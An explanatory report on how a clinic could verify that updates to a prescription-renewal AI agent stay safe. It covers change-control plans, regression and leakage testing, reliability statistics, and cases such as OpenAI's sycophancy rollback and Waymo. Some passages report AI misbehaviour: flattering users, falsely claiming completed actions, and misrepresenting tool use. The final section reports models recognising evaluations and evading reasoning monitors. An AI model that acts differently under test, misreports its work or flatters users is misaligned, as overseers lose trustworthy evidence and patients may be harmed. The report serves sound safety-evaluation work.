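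Passing the test, which requires a score of 3,000 out of 3,000, shows with 95 percent confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages that need a clinician. If 100 such messages arrive each day, it could still miss about one every ten days. The requirement is also harsh on good agents. An agent that missed only 1 in 10,000 would have a 26 percent chance of failing, and under the plan the clinic could not simply repeat the test.

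Clinicians would need 150 hours to label 3,000 messages at three minutes each. After that, software could check whether each new version passed them on, so weekly releases would be practical. But the staff who write the notes must not see the test messages, and the clinic would have to replace some of the messages regularly. Otherwise, the notes might work only on the test.

### Can a plan cover a new model?

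The clinic's plan leaves out the agent's largest change, which happens every six weeks. This is the main objection to using such plans for AI agents. A plan works for changes a manufacturer can foresee and specify, but a new general-purpose model may alter everything the agent does at once.

The objection needs some refinement, because retraining the intensive care software can also change every weight in its model. The FDA does not expect the manufacturer to predict the effect of each weight. It can accept the plan because the manufacturer controls the data and the training, and because the software can only sound an alarm or stay silent, so two error rates describe much of what could go wrong.

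The clinic has neither advantage. It does not know what data the supplier used or how the supplier trained the model, so it could write little for two of the protocol's four components. Its agent also writes messages, calls tools and keeps notes, so it can go wrong in far more ways than an alarm can. A new version could forward all 3,000 test messages to a clinician and still start telling patients who had missed a tablet to take two.

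The clinic could try to define the change by its results, with a plan that allowed any new model from the supplier that passed a long list of tests. The FDA offers some support for this, saying that more comprehensive testing may justify a broader set of changes. But such a plan would fit badly with the FDA's advice to list a few specific modifications, and with the IMDRF principle that plans should be "focused and bounded". The tests would also have to detect unexpected changes, which takes different methods from checking an expected improvement.

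A better option is to limit what the model can affect. The clinic could use it only to separate ordinary repeat requests from other messages. Conventional software would issue the prescriptions, and patients would receive only replies that a clinician had written in advance. A new model could then change only how messages were sorted. The clinic could set pass marks for missed symptoms and unnecessary referrals, much as the manufacturer of the intensive care software does for missed episodes and false alarms. A regulator might still object to the missing information about training, but it would at least know what the new model could alter. However, the agent could no longer ask follow-up questions or explain delays in its own words.

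Even this simpler plan depends on the supplier. Under the protocol, the clinic must not release a new version that fails, but it can comply only while the old version remains available. If the supplier withdraws the old version on the day it launches the new one, the clinic has to deviate from its plan or switch the agent off. Without the agent, clinicians would need 100 hours a day to handle 2,000 daily requests at three minutes each. The clinic therefore needs a contract that keeps the old version running until a replacement has passed, or a second model that it has already tested. It also needs a way to detect unannounced changes to a model. Akhtyamov suggests sending the model a fixed set of test prompts at intervals, which could reveal changes in its answers even if its version number stayed the same.

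## Checking that an update changed only what it was meant to change

When the clinic's supplier releases a new model, the clinic needs to know which of its agent's decisions will change. Software engineers face the same problem with every new version of a program. They use regression testing, which means rerunning the tests that the old version passed to see whether any now fail. Conventional programs usually give the same output for the same input, so a single failed test is strong evidence that the change broke something.

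*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adapts this practice to language models. It proposes a fixed set of test cases that represent core work and earlier failures. Software reruns them whenever someone changes the model or the prompt templates, or makes a major update to the documents the model consults. The new answers need not match the old ones word for word, but they must not contain new factual errors or weaker refusals. The clinic's set would include the message about swollen ankles. Passing would show that the agent still handles those cases, but not whether the update changed how it handles the rest of the 2,000 requests a day.

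### How an average hides changes

Suppose developers train a model further on medical questions, then test it on 1,000 questions about other subjects. It now gets 44 questions right that it used to get wrong, and 33 wrong that it used to get right, so its accuracy has risen by 1.1 percentage points. On another 22 questions, it gives a different wrong answer. In total, 99 answers have changed, though the rise in accuracy alone looks like a small, harmless improvement. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports these proportions from an experiment on a model with 7 billion weights.

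The same could happen at the clinic. If a new version of the agent stopped referring 40 harmless messages a day to clinicians but started renewing 30 prescriptions a day that it should have referred, its accuracy would improve.

Testers can see more by scoring groups of test cases separately. *CASPER* (2026) sorts them into "slices" of related cases that a model should handle about equally well. A drop across all messages about side effects would show the clinic where to look, whereas a single failure may be due to chance and an overall average is too coarse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found such uneven changes in a small manual comparison of Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format changed more.

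Another approach is to count changes without judging whether they are good or bad. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request, such as when one answers it and the other escalates it to a person. For the clinic, the main outcomes are renewing and referring. If the versions differed on 60 of 2,000 requests, the rate would be 3 percent. This measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a correct referral that now comes with bad advice.

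Clinicians can also use the disagreements to decide which requests to check. When both versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the error rate cannot have risen by more than the disagreement rate. The clinic's staff could review 60 requests in three hours, instead of all 2,000 in 100 hours. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turned this into a formal test and replayed it on 785 pairs of old and new models. Where people had to label cases, the test needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample. For 56 percent of the harmless updates it needed none, because the two models disagreed so rarely. The test's guarantee does not cover open-ended text that a judge has to grade.

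### Declaring where an update may act

A useful update is supposed to change some decisions, so a limit on all disagreement would block it. Usama and Qadir separate intended changes from out-of-scope changes, which affect inputs that the update was not meant to affect. Before training, the developer writes a rule that identifies the inputs the update may affect, which they call a declared change envelope. The developer also publishes a hash of the rule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the rule later. After training, software gives the old and new models the same inputs and compares their decisions outside the declared region. The rate of change there is the leakage:

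λ = P(old decision ≠ new decision | input outside the declared region).

Leakage counts all changes outside the region, including improvements, so nobody has to label the correct answers. The developer must set the region before training, because otherwise it could draw the region around whatever had changed and report zero leakage. A region that covered every input would also have zero leakage, so the developer must report how much of the traffic the region contains.

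Suppose the clinic releases a note explaining a phrase that patients use for a missed dose, and declares that the note may affect only messages containing that phrase. Of the day's 2,000 requests, 100 contain it. The new version changes the decision on 80 of those, as intended, and on 19 of the other 1,900. The versions disagree on almost 5 percent of all requests, but the leakage is only 1 percent (19 of 1,900). A regulator that has accepted a planned change could use the leakage figure to check that the change stayed within the plan.

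### How many comparisons are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for test cases without an error. If the true leakage were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no change would fall below 5 percent after 59 independent comparisons. So if the clinic decides in advance to compare 59 requests from outside the declared region, and no decision differs, it can say with 95 percent confidence that leakage is below 5 percent.

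The calculation no longer holds if the clinic keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good, because each check is another opportunity for them to look good by chance. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with leakage exactly at a 2 percent limit. A tester who recalculated a standard 95 percent bound after every five comparisons wrongly approved 33 percent of them.

Their main test allows people to look at any time. For each possible leakage rate *p*, it compares how well that rate predicts the results with how well a mixture of all rates from 0 to 1 does, giving every rate equal weight (statisticians call this a Beta(1,1) prior). After *n* comparisons with *s* changes, the ratio is

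*M* = B(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) / [*p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ],

where B is the beta function. If *p* is the true rate, the chance that *M* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. The tester can therefore rule out any rate for which *M* reaches 20. With no changes, the formula becomes

*M* = 1 / [(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For *p* = 5 percent, *M* first reaches 20 at *n* = 158, so the clinic needs about 100 extra comparisons to be free to stop at any time. If it commits to the 5 percent limit in advance, it can use another of Usama and Qadir's tests, which requires at most 72 comparisons and still allows continuous monitoring.

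Real updates usually cause some leakage, which raises the number of comparisons needed. At a 2 percent limit, the main test needs 451 comparisons if it finds no change, but typically about 2,340 if the true leakage is 1 percent.

The clinic would have 158 eligible requests within a few hours. But a 5 percent limit would allow 95 unintended changes a day among the other 1,900 requests. To lower the limit to 0.5 percent, the clinic would need about 2,130 comparisons without a change, which is slightly more than a day's requests. It should still spread the comparisons over a week or more, because patients may write about different problems on a Monday morning than on a Saturday night.

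### How far narrow updates reach

Usama and Qadir tested whether real updates stay within their declared scope. Their main pool contained 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and they counted a change whenever the updated model chose a different option. Most of the updates used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. One update trained the model on medical questions, another trained it on legal ones, and a third trained it to follow an invented company policy of filing science and technology news under business.

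| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the scope | Decisions changed outside it | Share of all changes that fell inside | Changed outside it after anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
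| Llama, policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

Across the medical, legal and policy updates trained with LoRA, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. This is partly because the scopes were small. Medical questions, for example, made up 18 percent of the pool. But decisions outside the scope also changed often, and none of these updates could pass the test at a 5 percent limit.

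The policy update leaked into so many unrelated questions because the model had learned the wrong rule. The training examples always listed the news categories in the same order, with business as option C and science and technology as option D. More than 80 percent of the answers that changed on unrelated questions switched to option C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, Qwen's leakage fell from 21.8 to 7.9 percent. Someone reading the training data would have found only news articles and might have concluded that the update could not affect a question about law.

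To reduce leakage further, Usama and Qadir used a known technique they call anchoring. During training, the developer also gives the model ordinary questions without correct answers, and penalises it when its answer probabilities move away from the old model's. The last column of the table shows the effect at one strength. With stronger anchoring where necessary, all six updates met the 5 percent limit after 200 to 1,750 comparisons, and met it again on questions the researchers had held back. Simpler remedies, such as training for less time, either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change.

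Anchoring reduced Qwen's improvement on medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It also did not reliably bring a third model family, Mistral, under the limit.

A low average can hide a badly affected group. One anchored update, which taught 400 deliberately false facts to Qwen, changed 5.3 percent of all decisions outside its scope, but about 90 percent of those on questions about subjects similar to the ones in the false facts. The clinic should therefore set separate limits for groups where errors are dangerous, such as patients on blood thinners.

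Leakage can also accumulate. If each update may change 5 percent of decisions outside its scope, the limits add up to 100 percent after 20 updates and no longer guarantee that any of those decisions have stayed the same. With an update every six weeks, the clinic would reach that point in a little over two years.

Only the company that trains a model can anchor it, and a supplier that wants its next model to be better at everything cannot declare a narrow scope for the update. The clinic can still run the comparison by sending a copy of each request to the new version, with the tool that issues prescriptions switched off, and counting the decisions that differ from those of the version in service. It would then learn how much the update affects its own work, even if the supplier had promised nothing.

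### When an unchanged model changes its answers

Even a frozen model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the comparison cannot assume that a different answer comes from a different model. Suppliers can remove the deliberate randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, but *Chronicle* (2026) notes that the model's output still may not repeat exactly. Servers process requests in batches, and which requests are in a batch slightly affects the numerical results. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model chooses, and that word affects the rest of the reply.

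Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with different batches. On multiple-choice questions, 0.4 to 1.2 percent of decisions changed, and nearly all of these had been close. When models worked through mathematics problems step by step, 4.0 to 6.8 percent of final answers changed.

In open-ended chat, replies varied too much between runs of the same model for the test to work. The researchers gave the models 2,000 real chat prompts and had another model judge whether two replies to the same prompt had substantially the same content. Rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 21.4 percent of Qwen's replies and 11.4 percent of Llama's. The medical update without anchoring altered 42.2 and 51.3 percent respectively, so the method could still detect that the model had changed. But no version could meet a limit of 5 or even 10 percent, because the old model exceeded both limits when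 compared with itself. The researchers did not check the judge against human readers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Before it tests an update, the clinic should therefore run its current agent twice on the same requests. If the two runs disagree on 1 percent of decisions, or 20 requests a day, the clinic cannot show that an update changes less than 1 percent, so it cannot show that the update meets the 0.5 percent limit, however many requests it compares. The two runs also identify prescriptions that the agent renews once and refers the other time, which a clinician should probably see.

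The clinic has another reason to restrict what its agent writes. After an update, the clinic can count how often the agent changes a decision to renew or refer, or chooses a different reply from those clinicians have approved. But if the agent writes its own advice, the clinic could miss, among thousands of harmless differences in wording, a reply that tells a patient to double a dose.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

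In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests, but it made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

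OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

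Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day.

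OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and publish each update's known limitations. These measures address both the missing test and the decision to release, in which OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a warning it had received.

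A list of tests can still omit behaviour that nobody expected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that depends less on guessing what might go wrong. The researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common the known kinds will be after release.

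The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The method correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency later changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. The new method also avoids most of the clues a model could use to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones.

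The forecasts of exact rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. One form of cheating, in which the model used a browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The clinic's agent handles only 84,000 requests between updates, so the clinic could replay all of them and still miss a rare, lethal mistake.

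### Comparing sequences of actions

Two versions of an agent can reach the same result through different actions. Suppose the clinic's current agent checks the drug-interaction database before every renewal, and a new version skips the check when a patient's record lists only one medicine. Both versions renew the same prescriptions in the test, so comparing their final decisions reveals no unintended change. Then a patient with one listed medicine writes that she has started taking St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can weaken some medicines, and the new version renews her prescription without checking for an interaction.

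*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of everything it did, from the outcome. Testers may need both, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The guide also recommends running each test several times. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts has a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

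Regression tests are expensive because each scenario has to be run many times. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Testing 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Simple agents are much cheaper to test, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each.

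*AgentAssay* lets a test return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail", so a team doesn't mistake too little evidence for a good result. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient reduced the number of runs by 78 percent. Bhardwaj also condensed each run into a "fingerprint" of features such as the tools the agent used. Comparing fingerprints detected 86 percent of changes in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. Such a comparison could reveal that the clinic's agent had stopped checking interactions. But it shows only that the agent's behavior has changed, and someone still has to decide whether the change is for the worse.

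Testers also want to replay past failures, but an agent rarely fails the same way twice, and the records its tools read may have changed. *Chronicle* records every model call and tool call in a failed run, so engineers can run new code at selected points while the recording supplies everything else. In a benchmark of six failures, complete replays were identical in all 20 repetitions, and the tests flagged every failure that the engineers had not yet fixed. This helps engineers check a repair to the harness, but if the recording supplies the model's answers, the test can't show what a new model would do.

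When a new model does something different from the old one, the recording contains no response to it. OpenAI dealt with this in a simulation based on 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent runs. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original run, a copy of the code and a database of earlier tool responses. A model that tried to tell simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. The clinic would also have to simulate patients, because its records contain no replies to questions the old agent never asked.

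Small changes to a harness need these tests as much as new models do. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
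- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep messages between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100.

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and trials by staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. Engineers needed more than a week to find it. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions from the instruction on length, but a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions, and removes lines one at a time to find out what each does. The clinic's tests should include a case in which a patient answers the agent's question two hours later.

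Few studies examine whether test results remain valid as an agent's memory, software and surroundings change. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues classified 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, and found 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 about this question. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that no comprehensive method yet exists for handling variation across an agent's prompts, model, tools, memory and environment.

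The clinic can still build a limited version of the leakage test. It first has to define when two runs count as the same. Software could compare only a few facts about each run: whether the agent renewed or referred, which medicine and dose it chose, and whether it checked for interactions first. Comparing every step would flag harmless differences, such as reading the patient's address before the medicine list. The clinic could then count how many requests differed between versions on each fact, and set a separate limit for each count. It might accept a few extra referrals, but have a clinician examine every request that the old version referred and the new one renewed.

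## How far past testing and use still count after a change

Suppose the clinic's agent has handled 84,000 requests without a harmful error when the supplier replaces its model. Clinicians review the requests that the old and new versions handle differently and find nothing alarming. The clinic would like to count the old version's record in favour of the new one, and it has good reason to. Showing that an error is rare takes so many requests that an agent updated every six weeks may never handle enough between updates.

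### The rule of three

A perfect record over *n* independent cases rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any error rate *p* above about 3/*n*, which is why a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. The figure comes from setting the chance of such a record to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

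*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If some deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the developer could learn something useful from a few million miles without one.

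Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

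Repairing faults as they appear does not get around this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined failures during the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear.

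Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to about 16 months. The clinic's agent partly fits this description, because testers can replay months of stored messages much faster than patients wrote them, but someone still has to decide whether each answer was right.

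### The clinic's 300,000 requests

Suppose the clinic will tolerate at most one harmful error in 100,000 requests, or one every 50 days. By the rule of three, it needs about 300,000 requests without a harmful error to show this, which takes 150 days. The supplier replaces the model after 42 days and 84,000 requests. If none of those requests led to a harmful error, the clinic can claim only that the rate is at most about one in 28,000, or one every 14 days. If the agent made one harmful error, the clinic would need about 474,000 requests instead of 300,000.

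Clinicians would need 15,000 hours to check 300,000 decisions at three minutes each. Waiting for complaints takes less work but gives weaker evidence. If patients and doctors reported only one harmful error in ten, 300,000 requests without a report would only support a claim that the harmful error rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the requests are independent. If patients renew every 28 days, the clinic's 2,000 daily requests come from about 56,000 people, each of whom asks about five times in 150 days. An error may depend on something in the patient's record, such as an allergy entered in the wrong field, in which case repeat requests from the same patient add little evidence. In the worst case, the clinic has only 56,000 separate trials, which support a claim of about 1 in 19,000.

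The requests must also resemble the ones the agent will receive later. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from its failures in another. A record from July and August is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in January, when more patients are taking antibiotics that interact with their regular medicines.

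Finally, the agent must stay the same. In 24 weeks, four versions of the model might handle 336,000 of the clinic's requests without error. The clinic could then claim that the versions' average error rate was below 1 in 100,000. But the version now in service handled only 84,000 of those requests, so the clinic can still claim only that this version's error rate is below 1 in 28,000. The day after an update, the new version has almost no record.

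### Carrying evidence to a new version

Engineers can carry evidence forward after a change, but they have to make an assumption in place of the trials they haven't run. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets them accept a component as "proven in use" if they show, from experience with a specific configuration, that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the new task. The component must have a narrow, clearly specified function, the old conditions of use must be close to the new ones, and the earlier users must have had a dependable way of recording failures. Anyone who later modifies the component has to follow the standard's normal procedure for changes.

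This works for a pressure sensor that factories have used unaltered for ten years. A supplier whose model has answered billions of questions for other customers cannot count that use as evidence for the clinic's agent, because those customers used different instructions and tools for different purposes, often with earlier versions of the model. Past use is stronger evidence for the code that checks doses and intervals, since that code may stay the same through many updates. However, a new model might propose kinds of prescriptions that the code has rarely checked.

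IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest of its four safety levels. But, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Another approach is to argue that the new version is probably safe because it resembles the last one, which was safe. Mechanical engineers often reason like this when they improve a trusted design in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini found the argument much weaker for software, because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A small repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the program may become. They report that in some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

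The similarity may lie in how a supplier works instead of in the product. If *n* earlier products have all met their target, and an assessor knows nothing else about the supplier, the probability that the next one will meet it is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The clinic receives about eight updates a year. If all eight were safe enough, the formula would give the next one a 90 percent chance of being safe enough too. Littlewood and Strigini consider such figures optimistic, since successive projects are rarely as alike as the formula assumes. The clinic also cannot be sure that all eight were safe enough, because it never had time to collect 300,000 requests for any of them.

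The clinic can avoid part of this problem by keeping the test cases and rerunning them on each new version, instead of relying on the old results. Suppose clinicians spend the 15,000 hours once to establish the right decision for 300,000 stored requests, and the current version gets them all right. If the next version decides 1 percent of them differently, clinicians need only 150 hours to review those 3,000 decisions. If none of the changed decisions is harmful, the new version has itself passed 300,000 trials. This still assumes that the stored requests resemble new ones and that nobody has tuned the agent to the test.

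### Starting from a belief

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier evidence with new trials, first stating how likely each possible error rate seems, then adjusting those beliefs as results come in. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who starts with no information and sees a failure-free run should give only even odds that another run of the same length will also be failure-free. So after 84,000 error-free requests, the clinic would have to assume a 50 percent chance of at least one harmful error in the next 84,000, even if the supplier changed nothing.

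A better starting belief gives a better answer, but few people can honestly say how likely they find every possible error rate. Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. In a simple version, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the error rate is at most some low value *ε*. The method then fills in the rest with the least favourable beliefs that fit. For a target rate *b*, these put all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and everything else just above *b*. After *n* error-free requests, the assessor's confidence that the agent meets the target is at least

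*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose the clinic's target is 1 in 100,000 and it wants to be 95 percent confident. The number of requests it needs depends heavily on how confident it already is that the new version errs at most once in a million:

| Confidence before the trial | Error-free requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 164 days |
| 80% | 173,000 | 87 days |
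| 90% | 83,000 | 42 days |

An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident can finish the assessment just before the next update. But most of the final confidence was there at the start, and the clinic has to justify that starting confidence. Eight good updates would not be enough, because each would need to have met a limit of one in a million, and showing this by testing would take three million requests for a single version.

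Even when an update is certain to be an improvement, judging it by starting from beliefs about the old version can be too optimistic. Suppose the clinic thinks the old version is equally likely to have no serious fault or to have one that causes an error in every 10,000 requests. After 84,000 error-free requests, it can practically rule out the fault. In the new version, the same fault, if present, causes only one error in 100,000 requests. This milder fault is harder to catch, so after 84,000 error-free requests there is still a 30 percent chance that it is there.

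The clinic can also reduce how much it has to prove about the model. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, safety software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. If an independent check caught nine in ten of the agent's harmful errors, the clinic would need to show only that the agent makes such errors in no more than 1 in 10,000 requests, which takes 30,000 requests, or 15 days. But the clinic would have to test the check on errors that the agent actually makes, because Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a message that confuses one language model may well confuse another.

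### Waymo's changing software

Waymo's self-driving taxis have built up one of the longest safety records of any AI system while their software kept changing. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously hurt or killed someone (about 3 instead of 58).

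The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, also found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), its study covered about 50 million miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there, but its analysis covers more miles and may count crashes differently.

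Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not answer their question. Their calculation requires a single unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. It also acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to draw firm conclusions about fatal crashes.

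How much a single release can show depends on which events are counted. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance and about 10 serious ones. If one release had driven all those miles without a serious crash, the rule of three would put its rate below 0.06 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.21. If it had driven them without a death, the rule would only put its death rate below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. The clinic could similarly judge each model version by its common errors, such as unnecessary referrals, but would have to combine versions to learn anything about rare ones.

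Waymo tests each candidate release against set criteria rather than approving it because of the old mileage. It uses the road record afterwards to check whether that process works. This is an argument from similarity, applied to the process. Earlier releases that passed the tests drove safely, so the next one that passes probably will too. The argument is stronger than the clinic's because Waymo controls its own software and has detailed records of its crashes. It still applies only to conditions similar to those already recorded. The cities in the analysis get hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

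### Software that recognises its test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in service. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that behaved differently in the two. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software, known in US law as a defeat device, that detected the test from signals such as speed, running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls at full strength during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed.

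In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements that showed the difference, taken with equipment on board cars driven on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall before it admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped regulators, since the cars could have passed it every time.

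Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to recognise a test, but a language model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Its training data include descriptions of tests, and developers grade its answers during much of its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked on very difficult hacking problems while an illegitimate shortcut was available in the surrounding software. It never took the shortcut, although an earlier model usually had. But in about half of the runs, its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

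Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, found so much awareness of being tested that it discounted its own reassuring results. In a statement quoted by the news outlet Transformer, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Transformer adds that the model writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so it may notice tests more often than the figures suggest. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

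The trend continued in the next version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These evaluations don't show that a model would handle prescriptions more carefully in a test. A model can notice a test and behave no differently, and most of the evaluations look for deliberate misconduct, not for a misread message about swollen ankles. But if the agent might be more careful when it recognises a test, the clinic's evidence is weaker. Suppose the agent recognised a random half of the test messages and made no errors on those. Then 300,000 error-free tests would count as only 150,000, and support a claim of 1 in 50,000. If it recognised all of them,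 the tests would provide no evidence about its behaviour in service. The agent might also recognise the dangerous cases most easily, because a message a clinician invented to contain a hidden symptom may not read like one from a patient.

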